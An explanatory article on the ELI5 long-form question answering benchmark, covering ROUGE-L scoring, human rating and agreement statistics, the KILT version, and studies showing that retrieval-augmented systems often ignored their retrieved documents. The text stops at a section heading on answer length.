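# Human evaluation of long answers and the ELI5 question answering benchmark

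## The ELI5 benchmark and how its answers are scored

Long-form question answering is the task of answering an open question with a paragraph or more, usually with the help of documents that the system looks up first. ELI5, which a team at Facebook released in 2019, was the first large benchmark for it. The system at the top of the benchmark's public leaderboard in April 2021 did not use the documents it looked up. Its builders, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), reported in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* that they discovered this by replacing the documents with random paragraphs from Wikipedia, which produced answers about as good as before. Neither the automatic score nor human judges had exposed the problem before this test.

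A long-form question cannot be answered with a single fact. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large collection of human preferences between long-form answers, defines it as a question that needs several sentences of explanation or reasoning, which excludes arithmetic, bare code and requests for a poem. A typical ELI5 question is how jellyfish function without brains. Definitions of a long answer vary. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) sets the threshold for question answering at 500 words, so the average ELI5 answer, at 130 words, would count as short.

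### From Reddit threads to a benchmark

The ELI5 benchmark is built from the subreddit "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for explanations that a five-year-old could follow. Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019), in *ELI5*, chose it because answers there should stand on their own and use simple language. They took threads up to July 2018 and kept those where the question and at least one answer each had at least two more upvotes than downvotes, which left 272,000 threads. In each thread, the answer with the most votes became the reference answer, the human-written text that a system's answer is compared with.

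This filter is lenient, because a score of two means only that someone other than the author approved of the post, and votes measure what readers liked, whether or not it was true. To check the answers, Fan and colleagues read 500 random question-answer pairs and judged that 94.5% of the reference answers fully addressed the question. They also noted that 63% of threads had at least one other answer good enough to pass the filter, so the reference is often one of several acceptable answers. In *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021) documented the dataset and warned that the answers are the opinions of Reddit users and not a ground truth.

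Most of the questions begin with "why" (45%) or "how" (27%), and they average 42 words because many people add a paragraph explaining exactly what puzzles them. Answers average 6.6 sentences, compared with about three words in SQuAD, a standard benchmark for short answers.

ELI5 is designed for systems that retrieve documents relevant to a question and pass them to a model that writes the answer. Fan and colleagues first tried Wikipedia, but it covered too few of the topics, so they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For each question they pulled the 100 most relevant pages, leaving out Reddit itself. These pages held a few hundred thousand words, far more than the models of 2019 could process. To shorten them, they picked out 15 passages by TF-IDF (a measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight), added a sentence of context on either side, and joined the result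 into one "support document" of about 860 words. In their sample of 500, the support document held the complete answer 65% of the time and something relevant 92% of the time, so about a third of the questions could not be fully answered from the document alone.

The last step was to divide the data into 237,000 questions for training, 10,000 for validation and 25,000 for testing. Fan and colleagues drew the validation and test questions from those with no close neighbour by TF-IDF, so that a model could not score well by remembering a near-identical question. (Krishna and colleagues later found that plenty of near-identical questions had slipped through.)

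The copy that most people downloaded is larger than the one in the 2019 paper, which has 272,000 questions in total. It has 272,634 training questions alone, a coincidental near-match, plus 9,812 for validation and 24,512 for testing, and its threads run to August 2019. Hugging Face, the main public host of such datasets, now lists its copy as defunct because Reddit changed the terms of access to its data. Researchers still use parts of it. *VeriCite* (2025) tests systems on a subset released by an earlier benchmark, ALCE. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a model trained on 10,000 ELI5 questions without the reference answers, on the grounds that they are too concise and give a single perspective.

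### ROUGE-L

The automatic score compares the words of a system's answer with the words of the reference answer. It comes from Lin, in *ROUGE*, a 2004 package for grading machine-written summaries. ROUGE-L rests on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Let the reference $X$ have $m$ words and the system's answer $Y$ have $n$ words, and write $LCS(X,Y)$ for the length of that list. Then

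$$R = \frac{LCS(X,Y)}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{LCS(X,Y)}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

Recall, $R$, is the share of the reference that appears in the answer, and precision, $P$, is the share of the answer that appears in the reference. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of recall relative to precision. The summarization contests that Lin worked with used a $\beta$ so large that only recall mattered. Fan and colleagues instead report F1, which sets $\beta = 1$ and simplifies to $2 \cdot LCS(X,Y)/(m+n)$. Papers on ELI5 multiply this score by 100. If a question has several reference answers, the answer receives its highest score against any of them.

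Lin illustrates the formula with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" has three of the four reference words in the same order and scores 0.75. The candidate "the gunman kill police" has only two in the same order and scores 0.5, even though it reverses who died. A third candidate, "the gunman police killed", also scores 0.5 although all four words match, because the formula counts only one of the two matching pieces.

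Accidental matches are far more likely under this formula when the texts are a paragraph or longer. Answers from Krishna and colleagues' system averaged 187 words. Against a 130-word reference, an answer of that length needs a common subsequence of only 39 words to score 24.6, which is about what the system scored. The formula also gives "the" and "is" the same weight as "neuron".

Lin checked ROUGE against human grades for summaries of up to 400 words. A summary's source text limits what a good summary can contain, but a "why" question can have many good answers that share few words. Fan and colleagues were aware of this. They defended ROUGE for ranking models of the same general type, but wrote that it cannot rate a model that composes its own sentences (an abstractive model) against one that copies sentences from the documents (an extractive model). They also proposed a narrower test,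 in which the model is given the first 80% of the reference answer and has to supply the rest, and found that it tracked human judgments of quality. The leaderboard kept full-answer ROUGE-L, and Krishna and colleagues later showed that trivial tricks easily raise it.

In the 2019 ELI5 paper, a model that saw only the question scored 22.7 on ROUGE-L, and the same kind of model scored 22.8 when it also had the support document. For another type of model, the document lowered the score from 23.1 to 20.5. Fan and colleagues noted the small differences among their question-to-answer models and moved on to a better training method. These scores alone don't show whether the documents contributed very little or ROUGE-L failed to measure what they contributed.

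The newer papers *VeriCite* and *Equipping Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Document Structure Awareness* (2025) score ELI5 answers by "claim recall" instead of word matching. The scorers list the claims in the reference answer, and a second model checks how many of them follow from the system's answer. This method tolerates paraphrase, but the claims counted as correct still come from a popular Reddit comment. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) reports that most evaluations still count matching strings or short runs of words.

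### The KILT version and its combined score

The 2021 leaderboard used a different version of ELI5, from a benchmark called KILT. Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) built *KILT* so that systems for fact checking, dialogue, question answering and other knowledge-heavy tasks could draw on one shared source. They linked eleven datasets to a single copy of Wikipedia from 1 August 2019, with 5.9 million articles. ELI5 had no Wikipedia evidence attached, so the researchers collected it. For each question, four retrieval systems proposed one passage each. Three crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) judged whether each passage contained enough evidence to answer the question, and the researchers kept a passage if at least two said yes.

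The crowdworkers barely agreed with one another. Their average kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement, was 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the same task on short-answer questions. Petroni and colleagues then checked by hand the cases where the passage and answer shared little wording. They ended up with evidence for 1,507 of the 3,000 validation questions and 600 of the 2,000 test questions. The 2021 study uses these questions. They lean towards topics that Wikipedia covers and that an existing retrieval system could find, which is a real restriction because Fan and colleagues had rejected Wikipedia for covering too little.

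KILT scores the retrieved documents as well as the answer. For ELI5, the retrieval score, R-precision, usually depends on whether the system's top-ranked page is one that the crowdworkers approved. The combined score, KILT ROUGE-L, is the ordinary ROUGE-L if the top page is right and zero if it is wrong, averaged over all questions. Petroni and colleagues wanted systems to support their answers with evidence, but the score checks the page and the answer separately and does not measure whether the answer is based on the page. A team could score well by taking its answers from a model that reads no documents and its pages from an unrelated search engine. Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence could come from a different system and that this would be hard to detect.

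The published figures allow a rough check of whether the right page helped. Dividing the combined score by the share of questions with a correct top page gives the average ROUGE-L on those questions. The table shows this average for the system from the 2021 study and for RAG and BART + DPR, two earlier systems that also pair a retriever with a language model.

| System | Correct top page | ROUGE-L, all questions | Combined score | ROUGE-L where the top page was correct (derived) |
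|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 11.0% | 14.1 | 1.7 | 15.4 |
| BART + DPR | 10.7% | 17.4 | 1.9 | 17.8 |
| Krishna and colleagues | 10.7% | 23.2 | 2.4 | 22.4 |

Answers scored about the same whether or not the system ranked the right page first. This is weak evidence about any one system, because the last column covers only about 65 of the 600 test questions per system and ROUGE-L is a crude measure. But it does show that the combined score adds little to its two parts. The combined score also ignores every page after the first, although the 2021 system read seven at a time.

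### What human raters did in 2019

Fan and colleagues did not rely on ROUGE alone. They ran three tests with crowdworkers, and three different people judged every item:

- 500 evaluations of fluency, on a five-point scale from "very poorly written" to "easily readable"
- 500 evaluations of whether an answer was correct
- 1,000 preferences between two answers to the same question, with instructions to weigh both readability and accuracy

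Raters preferred the reference answer to every model's output in at least 85.5% of cases. They preferred the best abstractive model to the extractive one in 57% of comparisons, and they preferred every alternative to a plain language model at least 91% of the time.

The crowdworkers who judged correctness saw only the question and the answer, not the support document, so they had to rely on what they already knew. Adding an "I don't know" button made little difference, as people pressed it only about 8% of the time. Fan and colleagues did a further 100 evaluations themselves with the support document at hand. They found 40% of the extractive answers accurate and only 19% of the abstractive ones fully accurate, though the abstractive answers were more often relevant (84% against 68%).

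The abstractive model was right about half as often as the extractive one, yet it had the higher ROUGE-L (23.1 against 17.5) and raters slightly preferred it. Relevance may explain the preference, and 100 evaluations is a small number. Still, two years before the 2021 study, the automatic score and the human preference had already both favoured a less accurate system.

The third test is a pairwise comparison, in which a judge sees two answers to one question and picks the better one. Most later work on long answers uses this format. Krishna and colleagues used it too, showing the answers in random order and allowing a tie. Judges don't have to decide what a 3 out of 5 means, but the results are only relative, so they don't show whether both answers were very good or very poor. Some of Krishna and colleagues' raters reported pairs of each kind.

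Such ratings are more trustworthy when different people give the same ones. Fan and colleagues found that at least two of the three raters nearly always agreed on whether an answer's fluency was good, neutral or bad, and that all three agreed about 60% of the time for most models. The first result is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because three people choosing at random among three options would produce at least one matching pair 78% of the time.

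Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. In the notation of Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, $J$ raters each put item $i$ into one category, and $x_{ic}$ of them choose category $c$. The share of rater pairs who agree on that item is

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_c x_{ic}^2 - J}{J(J-1)}$$

The observed agreement $P_o$ is the average of $P_i$ over all items. The agreement to expect by chance, $P_e$, is $\sum_c p_c^2$, where $p_c$ is the share of all ratings that went to category $c$. Then

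$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Suppose three raters choose between "answer A", "answer B" and "tie", and use each option equally often overall, so that $P_e = 1/3$. If they are unanimous on 40% of the pairs, split two to one on 50% and split three ways on 10%, then $P_o$ is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1/3 + 0$, or 0.57, and kappa is 0.35. At least two raters agreed on 90% of the pairs, but overall agreement was only about a third of the way from chance to full agreement. In the 2021 study, three crowdworkers who judged whether two questions were really the same reached a kappa of 0.29, which is "fair" on the usual verbal scale. Even a high kappa would not prove the ratings right, because raters who share a misconception will agree on it.

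Human ratings are used to train chat models as well as to rank them. Developers collect many pairwise comparisons, fit a second model to predict which answer a person would pick, and then train the chat model to write answers that the second model rates highly. If the people who made the comparisons could not tell a false explanation from a true one, this training does not favor the true one.

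## Testing whether answers used the retrieved documents

In the 2021 system, a retriever picked passages from Wikipedia, and a generator received them and wrote the answer. Krishna and colleagues trained the retriever first and then the generator. Training rewarded the generator for predicting what a Reddit user had written, which encouraged it to use the passages only as far as they helped with that prediction, and they helped very little.

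### How the 2021 system worked

ELI5's training questions come without any record of which documents answer them, so there was nothing to train a retriever on directly. Krishna and colleagues scaled up a workaround that Yacine Jernite, one of the creators of ELI5, had published in 2020: train the retriever to find answers instead of documents. A neural network turns every question and every answer into a vector, here a list of 128 numbers, and the dot product of two vectors serves as their matching score. For a batch of $n$ question-answer pairs, write $s_{ij}$ for the matching score between question $i$ and answer $j$. Training minimises the loss

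$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

The fraction is the probability of picking a question's own answer from all the answers in the batch, if an answer's chance of being picked grows exponentially with how well it matches the question. Lowering the loss moves a question's vector towards its own answer's vector and away from the others. Jernite used batches of 512 pairs, and Krishna and colleagues used 12,288, which makes picking the right answer much harder. With the larger batch, a retriever that could not tell the answers apart would have a loss of about 9.4 per question (the natural logarithm of 12,288), and a perfect one would have a loss near zero.

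When the system answers a question, the retriever searches Wikipedia paragraphs instead of Reddit answers and returns the seven with the highest matching scores. The same vectors can work for both only if Wikipedia paragraphs are similar enough to Reddit answers, which is plausible because Reddit answers are also about a paragraph long. Training raised the share of validation questions with a correct page ranked first from 6.6%, for the existing retriever that Krishna and colleagues started from, to 13.3%. With batches of 512, the share rose only to 6.8%.

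The generator was a Routing Transformer, a language model designed for long texts, with 486 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Krishna and colleagues pretrained it on about 28,000 Project Gutenberg books published before 1919. Their earlier attempts, which included pretraining on Wikipedia, had produced very short and sometimes incoherent answers, whereas the model learned from the books to write at length. They then trained it on ELI5. Each training example consisted of the seven passages, the question and the reference answer, in that order, and the model learned to predict the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each passage could be up to 288 tokens long, so up to 2,016 tokens of Wikipedia text preceded each question.

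The system scored a ROUGE-L of 23.2 on the KILT leaderboard, against 17.4 for BART + DPR and 14.1 for RAG. It got this score with the sampling setting $p = 0.6$, so the model drew each next word from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to 0.6. At $p = 0.9$ the answers were more varied and the score was 21.5.

### Replacing the passages with random ones

The random-document control replaces the retrieved passages with random Wikipedia paragraphs when the model writes its answers, and keeps the trained generator, questions and sampling setting the same. If the generator had been taking its content from the retrieved passages, the answers should have become worse. ROUGE-L on the validation questions went from 24.42 to 24.20. Raising the sampling setting $p$ from 0.6 to 0.9 lowered the score by 1.8 points, about eight times as much.

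ROUGE-L is a poor measure of whether an answer used the retrieved passages, so Krishna and colleagues also counted how many of the answer's words appeared in them. This count means little by itself, because an answer and a passage about jellyfish will share words even if the generator never saw the passage. To measure how much overlap occurs anyway, they made the same count for answers that the generator wrote with random passages. The table gives the results for $p = 0.6$.

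| Measure | Answers written with retrieved passages | Answers written with random passages | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 24.42 | 24.20 | – |
| Words found in the retrieved passages | 52.3% | 51.2% | 54.1% |
| Two-word sequences found in the retrieved passages | 9.0% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Nouns and numbers found in the retrieved passages | 34.4% | 31.7% | 28.8% |
| Nouns and numbers found in random passages | 11.9% | 12.1% | 15.1% |

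The rows for nouns and numbers are the most informative because they exclude words like "the" and anything the answer could have copied from the question. About 12% of an answer's nouns and numbers appear even in unrelated passages. Overlap with the retrieved passages was 22.5 points above that baseline for answers written with those passages and 19.6 points above it for answers written without them. The passages can therefore account for at most about 3 points of overlap. The gap was similar at $p = 0.9$ (32.4% against 30.2%), so the generator may have picked up an occasional word from the 2,000 tokens it read.

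Krishna and colleagues also checked whether answers that shared more words with their passages had higher ROUGE-L scores. The rank correlation was 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. This result adds less than the table does because answer quality is measured by ROUGE-L.

Replacing the retrieved passages with random ones would change nothing if the retrieved passages were mostly useless, so Krishna and colleagues repeated the test on the roughly 23% of validation questions for which at least one retrieved document matched the evidence that KILT's crowdworkers had approved. Answers written with retrieved passages scored 23.74 and those written with random ones scored 23.91. The correlation on these questions was 0.13. This mostly rules out poor retrieval as the explanation, but not completely, because KILT's evidence labels are for whole Wikipedia articles and the system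 reads single paragraphs, so it could have had the right article and the wrong paragraph. Human readers who compared answers from the two conditions had no clear preference either.

### Earlier results that pointed the same way

The 2019 ELI5 paper had already reported a similar result, with models scoring almost the same with and without the support document (22.8 and 22.7). This comparison was weaker than the 2021 control because it used two separately trained models instead of one model with its documents swapped. The documents did help in another test, in which Fan and colleagues gave each model the correct text of an answer up to some point and had it predict the next word. With the support document, accuracy on nouns rose from 21.7% to 27.6%, and accuracy on verbs and adjectives rose by 3 to 4 points.

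So the documents contained useful information, and the model could use some of it when predicting each next word of a human-written answer. The gain disappeared when the model had to write a whole answer, or even just the last fifth of one. In the last-fifth test, ROUGE-L was slightly lower with the document (28.6) than without it (29.5).

Fan and colleagues also observed that when the support document had little in common with the reference answer, the abstractive model's scores fell much less than those of the extractive model, which copies sentences. They counted this as a strength because real search results are often poor. Findings from 2021 suggest another possible explanation, since a model that mostly ignores its documents would show the same pattern.

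The KILT leaderboard showed similar signs. BART, the language model inside both RAG and BART + DPR, had a ROUGE-L score of 20.6 when it answered from the question alone. Adding a retriever lowered this to 17.4 in one system and 14.1 in the other. Some of the drop may come from shorter answers, which ROUGE-L penalises, but Krishna and colleagues could not check this because they did not have the text of the answers. They also looked at a public demonstration of Jernite's ELI5 system and saw no sign that it used the documents it retrieved.

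Krishna and colleagues mainly blamed the reference answers. The Reddit users who wrote them were not summarising Wikipedia, and only 28.8% of the nouns and numbers in their answers appear in the retrieved passages, a lower share than for the system's own answers. A model trained to reproduce such answers gains little from using the passages, and the researchers suspected that their model had learned to ignore them. They also blamed the many ELI5 test questions that have near-copies in the training data, which let a model answer from memory. They did not test the first explanation by training the same model on answers that stay close to their sources, but a later study by another group did something similar.

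### How much the control can establish

The control shows that the relevance of the passages made almost no difference to this model's answers. Retrieval might still be useful for long answers, because a different model, or the same model trained differently, might have used the same passages well.

There is a further difficulty, which Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, sets out formally. Suppose a model scores $S_{no}$ with no evidence, $S_{oracle}$ with exactly the right evidence, and $S_c$ with whatever evidence the system actually supplies. The share of the possible benefit that the model obtains is

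$$R_c = \frac{S_c - S_{no}}{S_{oracle} - S_{no}}$$

All three scores are necessary. Two systems that both score 0.60 with documents gain very different amounts from them if one scores 0.10 without them and the other 0.50. The ratio is also meaningful only if $S_{oracle}$ is greater than $S_{no}$. Xia lists several reasons it might not be: the model may already know the answer, the chosen evidence may be too narrow, or the score may not reflect the improvement.

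In the 2021 study, the closest equivalent to $S_{oracle}$ is the score on questions where the retriever found approved evidence, and the closest equivalent to $S_{no}$ is the score with random passages. The difference between them is −0.17, so the ratio is undefined under Xia's rule. ROUGE-L therefore cannot show whether the generator ignored good evidence or used it without the score reflecting that. The word counts matter so much to the argument because they need no reference answer and suggest that the generator ignored the evidence.

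A model that does worse with random passages may be missing the relevant text, or the irrelevant text may be distracting it. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), a test on Bangladeshi law, therefore compares retrieved text with no text and also with irrelevant text of the same length. The irrelevant text in the first version was about a quarter as long as the retrieved text, so the researchers rebuilt it to a median of 2,000 characters, against 2,002 for the retrieved text. The 2021 control replaced retrieved passages with comparable random ones and scores did not fall, so there was no drop to explain, but later studies did find drops.

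### What later studies found

Krishna and colleagues recommended that all research on long-form question answering report this control. Su, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading*, reported it for a system they built to rely on its documents. One component scores every retrieved sentence for how likely it is to contain the answer, and the generator can copy words from the high-scoring sentences. They also pretrained the system to restore missing words in a text with the help of related documents. Replacing the retrieved passages with random ones lowered its ROUGE-L from 24.72 to 22.84. A plain BART model with no documents scored 23.26, so some of the drop may come from the random passages distracting the system.

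However, Su and colleagues ran this test on MS MARCO, a dataset of questions that people typed into the Bing search engine, and not on ELI5, where their system also ranked first on the leaderboard. Their other results suggest that the retrieved documents would have mattered less on ELI5. They grouped questions by how much the retrieved text overlapped with the reference answer. On MS MARCO, ROUGE-L rose from 24.72 over all questions to 46.29 where the overlap was highest. On ELI5 it rose only from 26.35 to 27.17, and the highest group had just 27 questions. They also chose MS MARCO for their human evaluation because Wikipedia supports its questions better. These results fit the explanation that Krishna and colleagues gave, since the generator, a version of BART no larger than the 2021 model, used documents when it had learned from answers that resembled them.

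Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, brought the control back to ELI5 with models that had no special training on the dataset. They took 271 ELI5 questions and gave GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, a small open model, one of four sets of documents:

- passages that people had collected with a search engine to answer the question
- passages found by WebGPT, an OpenAI model trained to search the web
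- results from a plain Bing search
- as the random set, the WebGPT passages for a different question

A sentence counted as supported if a separate model judged that it followed from the WebGPT passages for the question. This model agreed with human annotators a little over 80% of the time. The passages supported 73.5% of GPT-3.5's sentences when it was given them, 33.5% when it was given random passages instead, and 34.0% when it was given no documents. The 2021 comparison of retrieved and random passages used nouns instead of whole sentences and showed a gap of 3 points, compared with 40 here. Alpaca's gap was 32 points.

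Chen and colleagues offered two reasons why their result differed from the 2021 one. The 2021 model had probably seen few relevant passages during training, so it learned to rely on what it had memorised, and the repeated questions in ELI5 made memorising useful. Their own models had not been trained on ELI5. They did not measure whether the documents made the answers better, because they considered the overall quality of long answers too hard to evaluate. An answer that follows its sources can still be wrong if the sources are wrong or irrelevant.

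The random-passage control is harder to interpret for GPT-4 because the model often declined to answer. Its answers averaged 480 words with no documents, 325 with the WebGPT passages, and 37 with random passages. Declining was reasonable, since the prompt had told it to use information from the documents. A low score with random passages shows that GPT-4 read the documents, but not that it needed them, because it could answer the questions without any.

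Prompts can also distort the results in the other direction. In 2024 Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random documents next to the correct one could improve short answers by up to about 35%. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the effect but traced most of it to the set-up. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens, and the software cut every answer off at 15. With these limits Llama 3, an open model from Meta, was right 14.6% of the time when given only the correct document, mostly because it produced placeholder text, and 68.7% of the time when twelve random documents were added. With a clearer prompt and a limit of 100 tokens, it was right 87.0% of the time with only the correct document and 85.4% with the random ones added. A control like the 2021 one could go wrong in the same way if the prompt or the length limit favours one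 of the two conditions.

Small models often fail to use a retrieved passage even when it contains the answer. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave each model passages containing the answers to questions it could not answer alone. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the exact answer 14.6% of the time, one with 1.5 billion did so 10.0% of the time, and one with 360 million never did. Under a more lenient count, the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 21%. The 2021 generator, with 486 million parameters, is near the bottom of this size range, so its size may have contributed. Size is unlikely to be the whole reason, given the results Su and colleagues obtained from BART with suitable training.

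Large current models depend on their documents when the answer exists nowhere else. *VELD-QA* (2026) tests models on questions about long documents with charts and tables. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra were nearly as accurate with retrieved pages as with the correct pages when the retriever had found all of the correct ones, but much less accurate when it had missed some. The Gemini models lost accuracy even when they had every necessary page, and they often cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it.

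Those questions have short, checkable answers. For longer answers, the closest recent evidence comes from medicine. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) measures how many of the statements a good answer must include are covered by a model's answer. Giving models retrieved passages did not reliably improve this coverage and sometimes reduced it, particularly for weaker models. Coverage was best when the retriever had found the supporting passage and the model had cited it.

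## Why answers that ignored the evidence still scored well

Almost none of the 2021 system's ROUGE-L score came from the retrieved passages. Krishna and colleagues explained the score by arguing that the model could answer repeated questions from memory and that ROUGE-L gives respectable scores to text that doesn't answer the question. The evidence for the second explanation is much stronger.

### Repeated questions

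People often ask the same questions on a forum. Fan and colleagues had screened for repeats with TF-IDF, which they applied to the question titles according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ELI5*. They also plotted ROUGE against how similar each validation question was to its closest training question, and found that similarity had very little effect. Finally, they tried a baseline that returns the answer to the most similar training question. It scored 12.5 on ROUGE-L, against 23.1 for their best model, and they concluded that memorising training answers was not enough.

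The first check is close to circular because it measured similarity with TF-IDF, as the screening had, and TF-IDF measures only shared words. "Why do my ears pop on a plane?" and "What causes that pressure in your head during takeoff?" are nearly the same question but share no words. The screening would let this pair through, and the plot would count it as dissimilar. So the plot could only detect the kind of overlap that the screening had already removed.

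Krishna and colleagues searched by meaning instead. They used their retriever, which had learned to give related questions similar vectors, to find the seven nearest training questions for each validation question. For 300 validation questions, three crowdworkers labeled each of the 2,100 resulting pairs as "approximately the same question", different questions on a similar topic, or unrelated. The researchers took the majority label for each pair and then checked the labels by hand. By this method, 81% of the 300 questions had at least one paraphrase in the training set, and all had at least one training question on a similar topic. Of the pairs, 39.5% were paraphrases, 47.8% shared a topic and 12.7% were unrelated.

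The workers' kappa was only 0.29, so they often disagreed about what counts as the same question, and the 81% depends heavily on the researchers' own checking. Requiring only one match in seven also magnifies labeling mistakes. If workers wrongly marked 5% of pairs as paraphrases at random, about 30% of questions with no paraphrase would appear to have one. But 39.5% of pairs is 2.8 paraphrases per validation question, or about 3.4 for each question that had any, so stray labels probably don't account for much of the 81%. That figure could also be too low, because the search stopped at seven and missed any paraphrase further down the list, which is why Krishna and colleagues wrote "at least 81%".

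They also tried an automatic classifier, a RoBERTa language model trained on question pairs from the website Quora. It found a paraphrase for only 43.6% of the validation questions. On the same 300 questions the crowdworkers saw, it found 46%, so the choice of sample explains about 2 points of the 37-point gap between the classifier and the crowdworkers, and the rest is disagreement about the same pairs. Krishna and colleagues noticed that the classifier often missed real paraphrases whose wording or sentence structure differed a lot, a milder form of TF-IDF's weakness. They also pointed out that only 37% of the Quora training pairs are paraphrases, but this can't explain much, because the crowdworkers judged 39.5% of their pairs to be paraphrases. Another likely reason is that the crowdworkers used a looser standard, since "approximately the same" probably covers more pairs than Quora's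 notion of a duplicate.

Earlier work on short-answer datasets had found the same problem. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) used three expert annotators instead of paraphrase classifiers, which produce both false positives and false negatives. The annotators found a duplicate in the training data for between 27.5% and 33.6% of test questions, under a stricter definition that also required the two questions to have the same answer. For ELI5, Mahapatra, Blagojevic and colleagues (2021), in *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks*, compared all the questions by sentence embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a sentence). From the distributions of similarity scores, they confirmed that the overlap was large but judged it much smaller than 81%. They gave no percentage of their own, and the share depends on how alike two questions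 must be to count as duplicates.

### Whether the repeats raised the score

If the system did well because it had memorised answers, it should have done worse on questions without a paraphrase in the training set. Krishna and colleagues compared its performance on questions with and without a paraphrase, once using the classifier's labels and once using the human labels.

| Labels | ROUGE-L, paraphrase in training | ROUGE-L, no paraphrase | Correct top page, paraphrase in training | Correct top page, no paraphrase |
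|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (1,507 questions) | 24.6 | 24.2 | 17.0% | 10.4% |
| Crowdworkers (300 questions) | 24.3 | 24.8 | 14.0% | 5.3% |

The repeated questions scored 0.4 higher with the classifier's labels but 0.5 lower with the more reliable human labels, although the human labels left only 53 questions in the group without paraphrases. Both differences are small compared with the system's lead on the KILT leaderboard of 2.6 points over BART answering without documents and about 6 over BART + DPR.

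The comparison could hide a real effect. On the 300 questions, the classifier found paraphrases for 46% and people found them for 81%. If the human labels are correct, at least 65% of the questions in the classifier's "no paraphrase" group did have a paraphrase. The human labels give a cleaner group, but every question in it still had a training question on a similar topic, and the model could have learned enough from that. And if ROUGE-L scores don't separate good answers from bad ones, they won't show the benefit of having memorised a good one.

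There is better evidence that the model learned its facts from ELI5. It was pretrained only on books from before 1919, yet it could explain that a Faraday cage protects modern electronics from solar flares, so it must have learned this while training on ELI5. It could have learned it from a training thread on the subject, even one that didn't paraphrase the test question.

The repeated questions had a clearer effect on the retriever, which ranked an approved page first much more often when a question had a paraphrase in the training set. This makes sense because the retriever had learned by matching these same training questions to their answers. Better retrieval didn't improve the answers, because the generator barely used the pages.

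### What ROUGE-L counts

Suppose the reference answer is "jellyfish have no brain but a net of nerves". The answer "jellyfish have a brain but no net of nerves" is wrong on both points. Both sentences have nine words, and seven of them appear in the same order (jellyfish, have, brain, but, net, of, nerves), so precision and recall are both 7/9 and the ROUGE-L score is 78. The answer "these animals rely on scattered neurons instead" is true but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

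Accidental matches push the scores of all paragraph-length answers into a narrow band, away from either extreme. Krishna and colleagues give the example of a question about protecting electronics from solar flares. A human-written reference answer scored 18.6, while an answer taken from an unrelated thread about internet "fast lanes" scored 19.4. The highest score, 24.8, went to an answer that the 2021 system wrote with random passages and that repeatedly mentioned how expensive the protection is.

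To see how wide the range of scores is, they scored several answers that were clearly not attempts at the task, along with human answers, which should score highest. The KILT test answers are hidden, so human scores are available only for the validation set.

| Answer scored | ROUGE-L, validation | ROUGE-L, test |
|---|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| Random answer from the training set | 16.2 | 15.5 |
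| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| Longest answer to the nearest training question | 20.7 | 18.7 |
| Longest reference answer, against the other references | 21.2 | – |
| 2021 system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Best-matching pair of reference answers | 26.2 | – |
| Best-matching answer to any of the seven nearest training questions | 28.5 | – |

A random answer to a different question scored as well as RAG on the validation set and better on the test set. Copying the question scored higher than BART + DPR on the validation set, though not on the test set. The best-matching pair of human answers scored only ten points higher than a random answer, and the 2021 system's score was about four-fifths of the way between them. That system also scored 3 points higher than the longest reference answer, although people who compared the two strongly preferred the reference.

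The human scores are not a reliable upper bound. Reddit users can read the existing answers before adding their own, and someone who wants to add something new will avoid repeating them, which lowers the match between answers in the same thread. Krishna and colleagues noted this and suggested that the 28.5 in the last row might be the better upper bound, since those answers come from other threads. But to get 28.5 they chose the answer that best matched the reference, which no real system could do. Choosing the best of all the answers to seven questions also makes a high score by chance more likely.

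The nearest training answer scored 20.7 here but 12.5 in the 2019 test of nearly the same baseline. Fan and colleagues found the nearest question by averaging word vectors, whereas Krishna and colleagues used a retriever trained on ELI5 and took the longest answer in the thread. KILT also scores each answer against about 12 references and keeps the best result. These differences make it hard to say how much of the extra 8 points comes from repeated questions.

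The copied question scores well because it contains the nouns that a human answer is likely to use. The 2021 system's answers also repeated words from the question. At the sampling setting $p = 0.6$, 13.4% of their nouns and numbers came from the question, compared with 8.3% in reference answers. At $p = 0.9$, the share fell to 9.1% and ROUGE-L fell from 24.4 to 22.6. Changing $p$ affects other things too, so the reduced repetition may explain only part of the drop in ROUGE-L.

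The system had also learned to write like a Reddit user. Its answer to why boats are white includes an aside about pirates and ends with a note beginning "Edit:", as if the writer had come back to add something. Swapping the retrieved passages for random ones changes neither the question nor the Reddit style, which largely explains why ROUGE-L did not change in the random-document control.

### Length

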